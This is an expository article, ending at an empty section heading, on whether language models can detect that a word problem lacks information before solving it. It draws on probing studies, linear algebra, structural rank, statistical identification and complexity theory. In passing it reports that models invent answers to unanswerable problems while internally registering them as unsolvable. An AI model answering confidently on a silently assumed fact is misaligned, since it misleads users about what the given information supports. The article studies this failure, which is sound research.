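# Can a language model detect that a problem is underdetermined before trying to solve it?

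## What it means to notice that information is missing

A theatre sold 100 tickets, adult tickets at 8 and child tickets at 5, for 680 in all. How many were adult tickets? A hundred child tickets would have brought in 500, and each adult ticket adds 3, so it takes 60 adult tickets to make up the other 180. Without the words "for 680 in all", the problem still reads like an ordinary school exercise, but any whole number from 0 to 100 could be the answer. Such a problem is underdetermined, which means that the facts it gives are consistent with more than one answer.

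Large language models often answer underdetermined problems anyway. With no total to work from, a model might assume that half the audience were adults and reply 50. The arithmetic would be right, so checking the working would not catch the error, which lies in an assumption the reply may never mention. In an extreme case, reported in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, "What is the value of a?" and supplied nothing else about a. The model reasoned in writing for several minutes and then answered 2.

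Real requests have gaps like this too. Li, Kim and Wang (2025) point out in *QuestBench* that users leave details out of maths problems and that robots act on a partial view of their surroundings. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) say that knowing when not to answer is as critical to reliable use as answering correctly.

A model that replies 50 may not have noticed that information is missing, or it may have noticed and answered anyway. The reply is the same in both cases, so researchers have begun to look inside the model. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found strong indications that models represent a question as unanswerable even while inventing an answer, at least for questions about a supplied passage. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar result for mathematics,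 where models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to decline the unsolvable ones. It is a further claim that a model detects specifically that a fact is missing, and does so before it writes anything.

### Four conditions that look alike

Restoring the total to the ticket problem but setting it at 900 makes the problem inconsistent, because a hundred tickets at 8 or less cannot bring in more than 800. In *Cognitive Schemas, Laws and Tasks*, Jakovác and Telcs (2026) call a task inconsistent when no assignment of values to its unknowns satisfies the constraints, and underdetermined when several mutually incompatible assignments do. Adding a fact can resolve an underdetermined problem, but fixing an inconsistent one requires withdrawing or correcting a fact it already contains.

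Jakovác and Telcs add that the competing assignments must differ in a way that matters to the task. Without the total, we can't tell how many adults came, but we can tell that the theatre took at least 500, because every possible mix of tickets brings in that much. Whether a problem is underdetermined therefore depends on both the facts and the question. Problems without numbers can be underdetermined too. In one of their examples, B is next to A and C is next to B, and the question is whether A is next to C. The task doesn't specify whether "next to" is transitive, so either answer is possible.

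An ambiguous problem also has several possible answers, so it is easy to confuse with one that is missing a fact. Li and colleagues separate the two by splitting problem-solving into two stages. The solver first turns the sentence into variables, constraints and a target, which is the quantity the question asks for, and then solves for the target. A sentence is ambiguous when the first stage can produce several different problems, each with its own answer. It is underspecified, their word for underdetermined, when the problem is clear but a value or constraint needed for the second stage is missing. In their example, Janet had some eggs and ate one. The question of how many she has now is clear, but answering it requires knowing how many she started with.

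Suppose the theatre sold its 100 tickets "for 680 with a booking charge of 30". If the 680 includes the charge, the tickets brought in 650 and 50 of them were adult tickets. If the charge is added on top, the answer is 60 again. Either reading gives a complete problem, but it is unclear which one the speaker meant. If the total is missing instead, that doubt does not arise. With a adult tickets, c child tickets and takings of T, the problem is to find a from a + c = 100 and 8a + 5c = T, but T is not given. Both faults can occur in the same sentence, and it is sensible to ask a clarifying question about either.

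Lastly, a question may be complete and still concern something that the model, or everybody, does not know. There is one true answer to how many adult tickets the theatre sold on a particular night in 1950, but it may be recorded only in a ledger that was never part of any model's training text. Nobody knows how many it will sell on a night ten years from now. A better-informed model might be able to answer the 1950 question. No amount of general knowledge would recover the deleted 680, but the person asking can probably look it up.

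Many datasets label all of this "unanswerable". Kirichenko and colleagues combine questions with unknown answers, missing specifications, false premises, subjective interpretations and outdated information. That mixture is reasonable for measuring whether models hold back when they should, but a detector that works on it might be responding mostly to something other than missing facts. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) more carefully distinguish three reasons why a question has no answer: the question omits the information, a supplied passage omits it, or no one knows it.

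Labels need checking even where the categories look right. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, have a category for queries that are "ambiguous or incomplete". Their sample question is when the film *Casino Royale* came out, with the qualifier "2006" removed. More than one film has that title, and each has its own release date. This is ambiguity under the distinction in *QuestBench*, so a finding about it does not necessarily apply to the tickets.

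### What a model computes before it writes

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review from mathematics education, observes that a problem in words and a problem in symbols are therefore technically the same kind of input. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes the steps that follow. The vectors pass through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each token's vector separately. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. The model uses the final hidden state of the last token to compute a probability for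 every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

In these models, a token's hidden states depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the hidden states for "100" cannot reflect whether a total appears later in the sentence. A missing fact also has no token of its own, so the hidden states can reflect its absence only once the problem is complete. The natural place to look is therefore the last prompt token, which the model reads just before it writes. Any information that influences the first word of the reply must reach that position by the last layer. In chat models, this token is often a formatting mark that opens the model's turn rather than the question mark that ends the problem.

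In practice, "before trying to solve" therefore means at the last prompt token, before the model generates any output. Kamiński and colleagues meet this condition exactly, running the model once over the prompt and recording the hidden states there without generating anything. Slobodkin and colleagues read the first generated token, which is a borderline case. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, sample 20 tokens from across the model's written solution, well after the model has begun its answer.

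The choice matters most for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. Halfway through that chain, the model may already have tried the ticket equations, got stuck and written that the total seems to be missing. A hidden state from that point could reflect the missing information only because the model has already written about it.

A model may have already tried to solve the problem by the time it processes the last prompt token. Qwen3-4B, the small model that Itai and colleagues mainly study, has 36 layers, and some arithmetic may well happen in them. A signal in a late layer might be a by-product of a failed calculation that the model never wrote out. Measuring the signal before the model writes anything therefore doesn't easily guarantee that it hasn't started solving the problem.

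To find out what a hidden state contains, researchers train a simple classifier, usually linear, called a probe. The probe predicts some property of the input, such as whether the problem is underdetermined, from the hidden state alone, without access to the prompt. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to judging from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim. Probes need to be fitted with some care to avoid misleading results.

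The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen underdetermined problem higher than a randomly chosen solvable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The share of problems the probe classifies correctly also depends on the cut-off, so an AUROC of 0.9 does not mean 90% accuracy.

### Four tests for a distinct internal state

Anyone who claims that a model has a distinct internal state for missing information needs to show that the state can be read before the model produces any output, that it reflects more than the problem's wording, that it differs from the states for other reasons not to answer, and that the model uses it.

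Readability is the easiest to establish and the weakest claim. It requires only a statistical link, measured by mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty left once Y is known. If half the problems in a test set are underdetermined, there is one bit of uncertainty about each problem before looking at the probe's output. If the probe classifies 90% of each kind correctly, about 0.47 bits remain, so its output carries about 0.53 bits of information. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) gives four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent something. The first is that the state carries information about that thing, and any amount above zero meets it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) distinguishes correlation from representation using the example of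 tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age without representing it to anything.

A probe can also score well by picking up something that accompanies the property of interest. Azaria and Mitchell's probe appeared to detect whether a model took a statement to be true, but the statements in its dataset contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The same problem can arise with unanswerable questions. The SelfAware dataset mixes questions that nobody can settle, such as whether people invented mathematics or discovered it, with ordinary factual ones from other sources. Kamiński and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.94 on this set with a classifier that uses only word counts from the text and has no access to the model, so a probe with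 the same score on those questions would show very little about the model.

The obvious remedy is to use a minimal pair, two problems that differ only in the fact that makes one of them solvable. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) builds its unsolvable puzzles this way, deleting a single example from a solvable original. But deletion also changes superficial features of a problem. The full ticket problem contains four numbers and the cut version three, so a classifier could tell them apart by counting, without understanding how the numbers are related. One could prevent this by putting the 680 back as an irrelevant fact, such as the number of seats in the hall, so that the problem would have four numbers again but remain unsolvable.

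It is harder to show that a model is responding specifically to missing information. A model might hold back because a question is ambiguous, because it lacks the knowledge, because the request is harmful, or perhaps just because the problem is difficult, and the same general state of reluctance could underlie all of these cases. Itai and colleagues give some reason to take this possibility seriously. For each of three causes (an ambiguous query, a gap in the model's knowledge, and a conflict with human values), they computed a direction, which is a vector along which the model's hidden states differ between inputs with and without that cause. The three directions shared a component.

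A signal for missing information should generalise across subjects but not to other kinds of request. Herrmann and Levinstein ask that a belief-like representation be uniform, meaning that the same decoding works across subjects. By that standard, a detector trained on ticket problems should also respond to the puzzle about A, B and C. It should not respond to a request for a lock-picking tutorial, which is one of the harmful requests in Itai and colleagues' data. A probe that fires for both the puzzle and the tutorial request is detecting something real other than missing information.

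Information can also be present in a model's hidden states without affecting what the model does, as Slobodkin and colleagues stress. Yetman compares this to a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink at the factory that printed it. For somebody finding their way with the map, it represents only the streets, because only the information about the streets guides what they do. Probing alone cannot show whether a model uses the information in its hidden states, and Kamiński and colleagues say that their own probe results are claims about decoding, not about causes.

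Xiros and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a problem was solvable and another to predict whether the model's response would treat it as solvable. The probes found different directions in the model's activations, and invented answers differed from honest refusals mainly along the second. They call what the first probe reads "knowledge", which somewhat overstates the result, because the probe's labels come from the dataset and not from the model's beliefs.

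Evidence that a model uses a candidate signal has to come from intervention. Researchers erase the signal, or add it to the hidden states while the model runs (called steering), and observe how the model's behaviour changes. The content of that change matters as well as its size. The philosopher Harding, whose criteria for representations of linguistic properties Herrmann and Levinstein discuss, requires that a representation be able, in principle, to misrepresent. Suppose someone switched on the "missing fact" state while a model read the complete ticket problem. If the state does represent a missing fact, the model should ask for the takings, even though the text gives them as 680. If the model merely declines to help, the state affects its behaviour but could just as well be a general tendency to refuse.

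## When the given facts fix the answer

The facts fix the answer to a problem if every assignment of values to the unknowns that fits those facts gives the same answer. Two assignments that fit the facts but give different answers are enough to prove that the problem is underdetermined. For example, if we know only that a theatre sold 100 tickets to adults and children, it could have sold 60 adult tickets and 40 child tickets, or 50 of each, so the facts don't fix the number of adult tickets.

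*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) uses this argument to show when the examples in a prompt are too few to settle a question. It also shows that, with finitely many candidate solutions, a set of facts fixes the answer exactly when, for every pair of candidates that disagree on the target, at least one fact tells them apart. The total of 100 doesn't distinguish 60 adults from 50, but the takings do, because they would be 680 with 60 adults and 650 with 50. The number of seats in the hall doesn't distinguish any pair.

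Listing every candidate is impossible when the unknowns can be any real numbers, but linear equations have a complete test that doesn't require a list.

### The row-space test

We can write the facts as Ax = b, where x is the vector of unknowns, each row of A holds the coefficients of one fact, and b is the vector of stated values. In the full ticket problem, x is (a, c), the rows of A are (1, 1) and (8, 5), and b is (100, 680). The target is a weighted sum of the unknowns, q·x. For the number of adult tickets, q = (1, 0).

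Suppose x₀ is one solution of Ax = b. If x is another, then A(x − x₀) = b − b = 0, so the two differ by a vector in the kernel of A, the set of vectors that A maps to zero. Adding any vector in the kernel to x₀ also gives a solution, so the full set of solutions is x₀ plus the kernel. If the only fact is a + c = 100, the kernel consists of the multiples of (1, −1). Adding one of these swaps child tickets for adult ones, or the reverse, without changing the total.

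The row space of A is the set of all weighted sums of its rows. If a solution exists, the facts fix q·x exactly when q lies in the row space. If q is a weighted sum of the rows, applying the same weights to the entries of b gives the target, whichever solution is true. If q is not, then by a standard result in linear algebra there is a kernel vector u with q·u ≠ 0, so x₀ and x₀ + u both satisfy every fact but give different targets. Alpay and Alakkad prove this for finite fields (number systems with finitely many elements), but the argument also works for ordinary numbers. Dufour and Hsiao (2007), in *Identification*, give an equivalent condition for the coefficients of a regression.

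In the full ticket problem, the weights are 1/3 and −5/3, because a third of (8, 5) minus five thirds of (1, 1) is (1, 0). The same combination of 680 and 100 gives a = 60. Without the takings, only the row (1, 1) is left, and no multiple of it equals (1, 0). One step along the kernel adds an adult and removes a child, which changes a by 1 and the takings by 3 but leaves a + c the same. The remaining row therefore determines a + c but not a or the takings.

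The test does not use the vector b. As long as the problem has a solution, whether the facts fix the answer depends on which quantities they describe, not on the numbers given for them. If the takings had been 650, the answer would have been 50, and the facts would still have fixed it. In principle, then, a solver could notice that the takings are missing without doing any of the arithmetic that would use them.

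### Why counting equations goes wrong

Counting equations and unknowns is a popular shortcut that works for the ticket problem as it stands but fails when the problem is changed slightly. Under this shortcut, two unknowns need two equations, and a problem with fewer equations than unknowns is missing a fact.

Suppose every ticket has two stubs and the theatre collected 200 of them. That adds the equation 2a + 2c = 200, giving two equations for two unknowns. But the new row is twice the old one, so the kernel hasn't changed. The relevant count is the rank of A, the number of rows left after discarding any that are weighted sums of the others. Here the rank is 1, and a is still free.

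Now suppose the theatre also sold s senior tickets at the child price of 5, with 100 tickets and takings of 680 as before. The equations are a + c + s = 100 and 8a + 5c + 5s = 680. These two equations cannot determine all three unknowns, because any split between child and senior tickets with the same total fits them equally well. But the weights used earlier still give the number of adult tickets, since a third of the takings minus five thirds of the total is a = 60. Alpay and Alakkad distinguish between determining the answer to a particular query and determining the underlying parameters, since a context can do the first without the second. Here the query is how many adult tickets were sold, so a test set that labelled the problem "missing information" would be wrong.

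The row-space test assumes that the unknowns can take any real values that satisfy the equations, but ticket counts must be non-negative whole numbers. Suppose the takings were 13 and nobody had counted the tickets. The equation 8a + 5c = 13 has infinitely many real solutions, but the only possible ticket counts are a = c = 1, because two adult tickets would already cost 16, and with no adult tickets the takings would be a multiple of 5. An inequality can also fix the answer. If 100 tickets brought in at least 800, all of them were adult tickets.

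Extra restrictions like these can only remove solutions, so a target that the equations fix over the real numbers stays fixed unless no solution remains. A target that fails the row-space test may still be fixed by an unstated fact, such as that theatres don't sell half a ticket. Whoever labels a set of word problems has to decide which unstated facts to count as given.

### Structural rank

Engineers still count constraints, but more carefully. They draw a graph with the equations on one side and the unknowns on the other, and connect each equation to the unknowns in it. A matching is a set of these connections in which no equation or unknown appears more than once. The size of the largest matching is the structural rank, which Dulmage and Mendelsohn call the term rank in *Coverings of Bipartite Graphs* (1958). It depends only on where the non-zero coefficients of A are, not on their values.

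Their paper also gives a way of splitting such a graph into parts, now known as the Dulmage-Mendelsohn decomposition. A variant of the theatre problem shows what this adds to a simple count. In this version, the ticket prices are left out, and the theatre also sold p programmes, which cost 2 each and brought in 90. Each programme had 4 pages, for a total of 180. The facts a + c = 100, 2p = 90 and 4p = 180 give three equations for three unknowns, but two of the equations involve only p, which leaves one equation for both a and c.

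The decomposition finds this imbalance by following paths from the unknowns and equations that a largest matching leaves unpaired, as *The Mathematical Foundations of Physical Systems Modeling Languages* (2020) explains. One largest matching pairs a + c = 100 with a, and 2p = 90 with p, which leaves the unknown c and the equation 4p = 180 unpaired. A path from c goes to any equation that contains it, then to the unknown paired with that equation, and so on. Here it runs from c through a + c = 100 to a, and everything on it belongs to the underdetermined part. The path from 4p = 180 runs through p to 2p = 90 and gives the overdetermined part. Anything that no such path reaches is well-determined. Every largest matching gives the same three parts.

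Deleting the page count moves p into the well-determined part and leaves a and c where they were. A question about programmes then has an answer, even though the problem as a whole does not. *Parameter Invariance Analysis of Moment Equations Using Dulmage-Mendelsohn Decomposition* (2025) uses the method to extract the fully determined quantities from an underdetermined set of equations.

*Structural Methods for handling mode changes in multimode DAE systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2025) explains why compilers for physical simulations rely on this kind of analysis. In Modelica, a language for modelling machines and other physical systems, the user enters the parameter values only after the program has compiled, so the compiler has to judge from the structure alone whether a model has too many equations, too few, or the right number. One of the paper's examples is a ball on a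 rope. The equations cover free flight and a taut rope but leave open whether the ball bounces when the rope tightens, so they don't determine its motion afterwards. The paper's method looks for underspecified changes like this during compilation and reports them before any simulation runs.

Ignoring the coefficients can give the wrong answer. Benveniste and colleagues describe a perfect matching, one that uses every equation and every unknown, as necessary and "generically sufficient" for a unique solution. "Generically" means for almost all values of the non-zero coefficients. A perfect matching is not enough when the coefficients happen to make the equations redundant or contradictory, as the simple numbers in school exercises do fairly often.

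| Facts | Unknowns | Equations | Structural rank | Rank | Is a fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + c = 100 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| a + c = 100, 8a + 5c = 680 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| a + c = 100, 2a + 2c = 200 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | No |
| a + c + s = 100, 8a + 5c + 5s = 680 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 8a + 5c = 13, whole non-negative numbers | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The stub problem in the third row has a perfect matching, so the structural test passes it although a is free. The test makes the opposite mistake with the senior tickets. The decomposition puts all three unknowns in the underdetermined part, although a can be worked out, but only because child and senior tickets have the same price. The graph also can't distinguish a redundant fact from a contradictory one, as *Reduction of constraint systems* (2014) points out. The 180 pages agree with the programme takings and 200 pages would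 not, but both versions have the same graph.

These exceptions make good test problems. If a model's internal signal matches the last column of the table even where judging by the counts would give the opposite answer, the signal is tracking something closer to solvability than to the number of equations.

### Identifiability in statistics

Statisticians face a form of the same question when they ask whether even an unlimited sample of data would determine the value of a parameter. *The Identification of Structural Characteristics* (Koopmans and Reiersol, 1950) calls two explanations observationally equivalent if they generate the same distribution of data. A parameter is identified if it has the same value in every explanation equivalent to the true one. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) gives the usual definition for a whole model, which is roughly that different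 parameter values always produce different data distributions.

Dufour and Hsiao illustrate the definition with a normal variable whose mean is μ₁ − μ₂. Enough data will reveal the mean, say 4, and the variance. But no amount of data will distinguish μ₁ = 10 and μ₂ = 6 from μ₁ = 7 and μ₂ = 3. The difference is identified but μ₁ and μ₂ are not, just as a + c was fixed while a was free. An outside fact can identify them. If we also know that μ₂ is three times μ₁, then μ₁ must be −2 and μ₂ −6.

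Whether the given facts fix the answer sometimes depends on the shape of a distribution, which counting equations would not reveal. Koopmans and Reiersol consider the problem of finding the slope of a straight line relating two quantities, each measured with error. They assume that the errors are normal and independent of the true values. If the true values are also normal, the measurements are jointly normal, and five numbers (two means, two variances and a covariance) describe their distribution completely. Those numbers are compatible with any slope. If the true values are not normal, the equations are the same, but the measurements carry further information, in statistics such as skewness, that can be enough to fix the slope.

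The statistical counterpart of the rank test uses the information matrix. Its entry for parameters i and j is the expected value of (∂ ln f/∂θᵢ)(∂ ln f/∂θⱼ), where f is the probability density of the data. The matrix measures how strongly the distribution responds to small changes in the parameters. Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, showed that, under weak regularity conditions, a parameter vector is locally identifiable (no other nearby value gives the same distribution) exactly when this matrix has full rank.

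Suppose an usher's count of an audience with a adults and c children is a + c plus a normal error with variance 1. The information matrix for (a, c) has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), so its determinant is 0. The count alone can't identify a and c, because replacing a child with an adult leaves its distribution unchanged. If we also have an independent reading of the takings, 8a + 5c, with an error of the same variance, the rows become (65, 41) and (41, 26). The determinant is then 9, so a and c are both identified.

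A local test can miss alternatives that are further away. If the data are normal with mean θ² and variance 1, the information about θ is 4θ². At θ = 3 the information is 36, so θ passes the test, but θ = −3 gives the same distribution of data. At θ = 0 the information is zero, yet θ is identified because no other value gives a mean of 0. Rothenberg's theorem doesn't apply at that point because it requires the rank of the matrix to stay constant nearby, as the notes titled *Rothenberg (1971)* explain. For word problems, missing a distant alternative is the more worrying failure. Given "The square of a number is 9", a test that checks only near 3 would miss −3.

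The vocabulary has grown since 1950. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2019) counts over two dozen terms for identification in econometrics. One of them, set identification, covers cases where the evidence narrows a value to a set of possibilities without fixing it, as the total of 100 tickets narrows the takings to between 500 and 800. An underdetermined problem can therefore have an informative answer, though not the single number the question asks for.

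### When a fixed answer is still unreliable

In 1902 the mathematician Jacques Hadamard introduced the conditions that now define a well-posed problem. A solution must exist, it must be unique, and it must change continuously with the data. An inconsistent problem violates the first condition and an underdetermined one usually violates the second, though, as in the senior tickets example, a target can be unique even when the full solution isn't. Instability violates the third condition and can look very much like missing information.

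Suppose an adult ticket weighs 1.001 grams, a child ticket weighs 1 gram, and a stack of 100 tickets weighs 100.05 grams. If a is the number of adult tickets and c is the number of child tickets, then a + c = 100 and 1.001a + c = 100.05. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.001a = 0.05, so a = 50. If the scale had shown 0.01 grams more, a would be 60.

Strictly speaking, this problem meets all three of Hadamard's conditions. The answer exists, is unique, and varies continuously with the weight, but it varies so steeply that numerical analysts would call the problem ill-conditioned. If the scale is accurate to within 0.05 grams, a reading of 100.05 grams is compatible with any number of adults from 0 to 100, which is all we knew before weighing the stack. Dufour and Hsiao describe the same situation in economics as weak identification, where a parameter is formally identified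 but the practical consequences are essentially the same as if it were not.

Whether a word problem has a fixed answer can depend on whether the author means a number exactly. "The tickets weigh 100.05 grams" fixes the answer, but adding "about" before the number may leave it open. The exact version has no missing fact, so an internal signal that responded equally to it and to a problem that gives no weight would be detecting difficulty or the answer's sensitivity to the number.

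### Choosing an answer by assumption

People who need an answer to an underdetermined problem often add an assumption that selects one. In numerical work this is called regularization, and a common form prefers small values. Given only a + c = 100, choose a and c to minimise

(a + c − 100)² + λ(a² + c²),

where λ is a small positive number. The first term penalises disagreement with the fact and the second penalises large values. By symmetry a and c come out equal, at 100/(2 + λ), and as λ shrinks towards zero both approach 50.

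The answer of 50 comes from the penalty, not from any fact about the theatre. The penalty treats a and c alike and is larger for an uneven pair than for an even one. A penalty on the distance from last week's sales of 70 adults and 30 children would give 70. More generally, Dufour and Hsiao point out that when a regression's data leave some coefficients undetermined, the least-squares equations have many solutions, and each standard method for picking one corresponds to a different restriction on the coefficients.

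Regularization also stabilizes an unstable problem. With the same penalty and λ = 0.01, the estimate of a for the weighed tickets is about 49.9 whether the scale reads 100.05 or 100.06. The estimate no longer jumps, but if the true number was 60, the method has discarded the only evidence for it.

A Bayesian makes the assumption through a prior, a probability distribution over the unknowns before seeing the evidence. Suppose each ticket is equally likely to be adult or child, independently of the others. Learning that there were 100 tickets then gives an expected 50 adults with a standard deviation of 5, so the number very probably lies between 40 and 60. All the precision about the mix comes from the prior, since a theatre that had sold 90 adult tickets would have reported the same total. Dufour and Hsiao write that unidentifiability "causes no real difficulty" in the Bayesian approach,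 in the sense that a proper prior always leads to a proper posterior. They add that an experiment can inform us about a parameter only if the parameter is identified in the classical sense.

A solver that fills a gap with a typical value does much the same thing. Assuming that half the audience were adults adds the equation a − c = 0. The new row (1, −1) raises the rank to 2, and 50 is then the correct answer to the enlarged problem. A language model that invents a missing value in effect adds a row like this one. The assumption may be sensible if it rests on knowledge of theatres. Koopmans and Reiersol allow researchers to base a model's specification on prior knowledge and perhaps on simplicity, but "not on the desire for identifiability" of whatever they happen to be interested in. An assumption made only to get a number fails that standard.

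It also matters whether the solver discloses the assumption. A statistician who reports λ or a prior lets readers change it and see how far the answer moves. The answer "50, if half of them were adults" lets readers do the same, and it follows from the given facts, while "50" alone does not.

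## Whether the check is easier than solving

To detect a missing fact before trying to solve a problem, a model needs a way to tell, without first finding the answer, whether the given facts determine it. How much work this saves depends on the kind of problem.

For linear equations, the check saves little work compared with solving. The row-space test ignores the stated values, but it is usually done by elimination, subtracting multiples of some rows from others, which is also how one solves the equations. With n equations and n unknowns, elimination takes roughly n³ operations on the coefficients and only about n² more on the stated values. In the ticket problem, a solver who has found the weights 1/3 and −5/3 only has to multiply them by 680 and 100 and add the results.

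The test assumes that the equations have a solution, and checking this requires the stated values. In the two-stub example, changing the count from 200 stubs to 210 would contradict the total of 100 tickets but leave the coefficients unchanged. A detector that used only the coefficients could not tell the underdetermined version from the inconsistent one.

### Tracing what the target depends on

Many school word problems are simpler, because each sentence defines one quantity in terms of others. Here is an example:

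> The stalls have as many seats as the circle and the balcony together. The circle has 15 more seats than the balcony. The bar has three times as many stools as the foyer has benches, and the foyer has 4 benches. How many seats are in the stalls?

A solver can check this problem by starting from the target and working backwards:

1. The stalls depend on the circle and the balcony, so look up both.
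2. The circle depends on the balcony, which is already on the list.
3. No sentence gives the balcony a value or defines it through anything else, so a fact is missing.

The trace takes no arithmetic. It never reaches the bar or the foyer, so deleting the number of benches would not change the result. If the problem added that the balcony has 40 seats, every path would end at a number, and the solver could work forwards to find 55 seats in the circle and 95 in the stalls. The trace visits each quantity at most once, so the number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of dependencies.

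Li and colleagues call this backward search and use its depth as one measure of a problem's difficulty. In QuestBench's school maths problems, the depth averages 2.1 and never exceeds 7. They also describe a brute-force alternative that tests the variables one at a time to see whether learning each one's value would settle the target. If s of the N variables would settle it, testing them in random order takes (N + 1)/(s + 1) tries on average. That comes to about 5 tries for the school maths problems and 18.5 for the planning problems.

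If each quantity has a single definition and every path ends at a number, the facts determine the answer. But a path that ends at a quantity with no value does not prove that the problem is underdetermined. Suppose the question were how many more seats the circle has than the balcony. The path would end at the balcony, whose seat count is unknown, but the answer would still be 15 because the unknown cancels out.

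Tracing also fails when quantities are defined in terms of each other. In the ticket problem, the total gives the number of adult tickets only if we know the number of child tickets, and the takings give the number of child tickets only if we know the number of adult tickets. The facts fix both quantities, but the trace goes round without reaching a number, so equations like these require elimination.

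### When the check needs a search

Suppose Ana, Ben, Cal and Dee are performers who need dressing rooms. Ana won't share with Ben, Ben won't share with Cal, and Cal won't share with Dee. Ana has room 1. Which room does Dee have?

If there are only two rooms, Ben must be in room 2, Cal in room 1 and Dee in room 2. With three rooms, Ben could take room 2 and Cal room 1, and Dee could then take either room 2 or room 3. These two arrangements prove that the problem is underdetermined, and checking them only requires comparing each with the list of refusals.

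Proving that no such pair exists can be much harder. Faster methods exist for a short chain of refusals, but no known method is fast in every case for a large cast with many interlocking refusals. In complexity theory, a yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that one can check in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is in coNP if every "no" has such a proof. The question "Do two solutions disagree on the target?" is in NP, so "Do all solutions agree on it?" is in coNP.

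Bordeaux, Cadoli and Mancini (2014), in *A Unifying Framework for Structural Properties of CSPs*, proved that checking whether a variable has a particular value in every solution is coNP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in coNP. They proved the same for checking whether some variables determine another. Their argument for the second result works by adding a variable to any constraint puzzle, such as a light switch that no rule mentions. If the puzzle has a solution, the switch can be either on or off, so two solutions differ on it, whereas an unsolvable puzzle has no such pair. Anyone who could always tell whether such a pair exists could therefore tell whether any puzzle is solvable.

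That argument depends on puzzles that might be inconsistent, but the check is still hard when one solution is already known. *Measuring Sudoku Difficulty* (2026) cites a result by Yato and Seta about Sudoku grids of any size. Given one completed grid, checking whether a second also fits the clues is as hard as checking for a second solution to any problem in NP. The result describes how the effort grows with grid size, so it doesn't directly describe the effort for an ordinary 9×9 puzzle.

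A problem has a fixed answer if at least one solution exists and all solutions agree on the target. The first condition is in NP and the second is in coNP. *On the Strength of Uniqueness Quantification in Primitive Positive Formulas* (2019) makes the same split for the question of whether a logical formula has exactly one solution. In *Recognizing Frozen Variables in Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Krokhin and Jonsson (2003) studied variables that take the same value in every solution. They found that recognising such a variable can be tractable, NP-complete, coNP-complete or DP-complete, depending on which kinds of constraint the problem allows. DP is the class of questions that combine one NP condition with one coNP condition.

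The two-room puzzle belongs to a tractable group. One can check whether the facts fix a target by setting it to each possible value and seeing which values leave a solution. If solving is fast, and setting the target leaves a problem of the same kind, the check is fast too. Bordeaux and colleagues list several such kinds for variables with two values, including constraints on at most two variables and Horn clauses, which cover rules of the form "if A and B, then C". QuestBench's logic problems use rules like that, such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", so they have a fast check even though they look like puzzles that need a search.

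Checking that a problem has a unique answer is sometimes far easier than solving it. Bordeaux and colleagues give the example of factoring 627,239, which is the product of two different primes. If the question asks for the smaller prime, we can tell that the answer is unique without knowing that it is 787, because a number has only one factorisation into primes. The same is true of a product with hundreds of digits, although finding its factors is so hard that public-key cryptography has relied on the difficulty. A model could pass this kind of check by recognising the form of the question.

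Finding the smallest set of facts that forces an answer is harder than noticing that facts are missing. With a finite list of candidate solutions, a set of facts is enough if every pair of candidates with different target values is separated by at least one fact, which can be checked pair by pair. Choosing the fewest facts that separate all those pairs is a version of the set-cover problem, and Alpay and Alakkad prove that it is NP-complete even when every answer is yes or no.

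The task gets harder still when rules define the candidates instead of a list. Nagao and Sekiguchi (2025), in *Meta Theorem for Hardness on FCP-Problem*, study the smallest number of clues that leaves a puzzle with one solution. For several NP-complete puzzles, deciding whether k clues can be enough is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, whose problems may require a search even for a machine that can answer any NP question in one step. This matters for keeping the number of clarifying questions to a minimum, but a model can detect that information is missing without solving that problem.

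| Task | Method | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Check a problem with one definition per quantity and no circles | Trace back from the target | Proportional to the number of dependencies |
| Check linear equations | Row-space test | About n³ operations |
| Check two-valued problems made of Horn clauses | Try each value of the target | Polynomial |
| Check finite constraint problems in general | Rule out two solutions that disagree | coNP-complete |
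| Find the fewest facts that force an answer, from listed candidates | Cover every disagreeing pair | NP-complete |
| Find the fewest clues, with candidates defined by rules | Search over sets of clues | Σ₂ᵖ-complete for several puzzles |

A quick early check is realistic for ordinary word problems and some kinds of logic puzzle. For constraint problems in general, a quick detector must sometimes be wrong or stay undecided, unless every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time. Small puzzles are an exception because even an exhaustive search takes little time.

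### How far a transformer can trace in one pass

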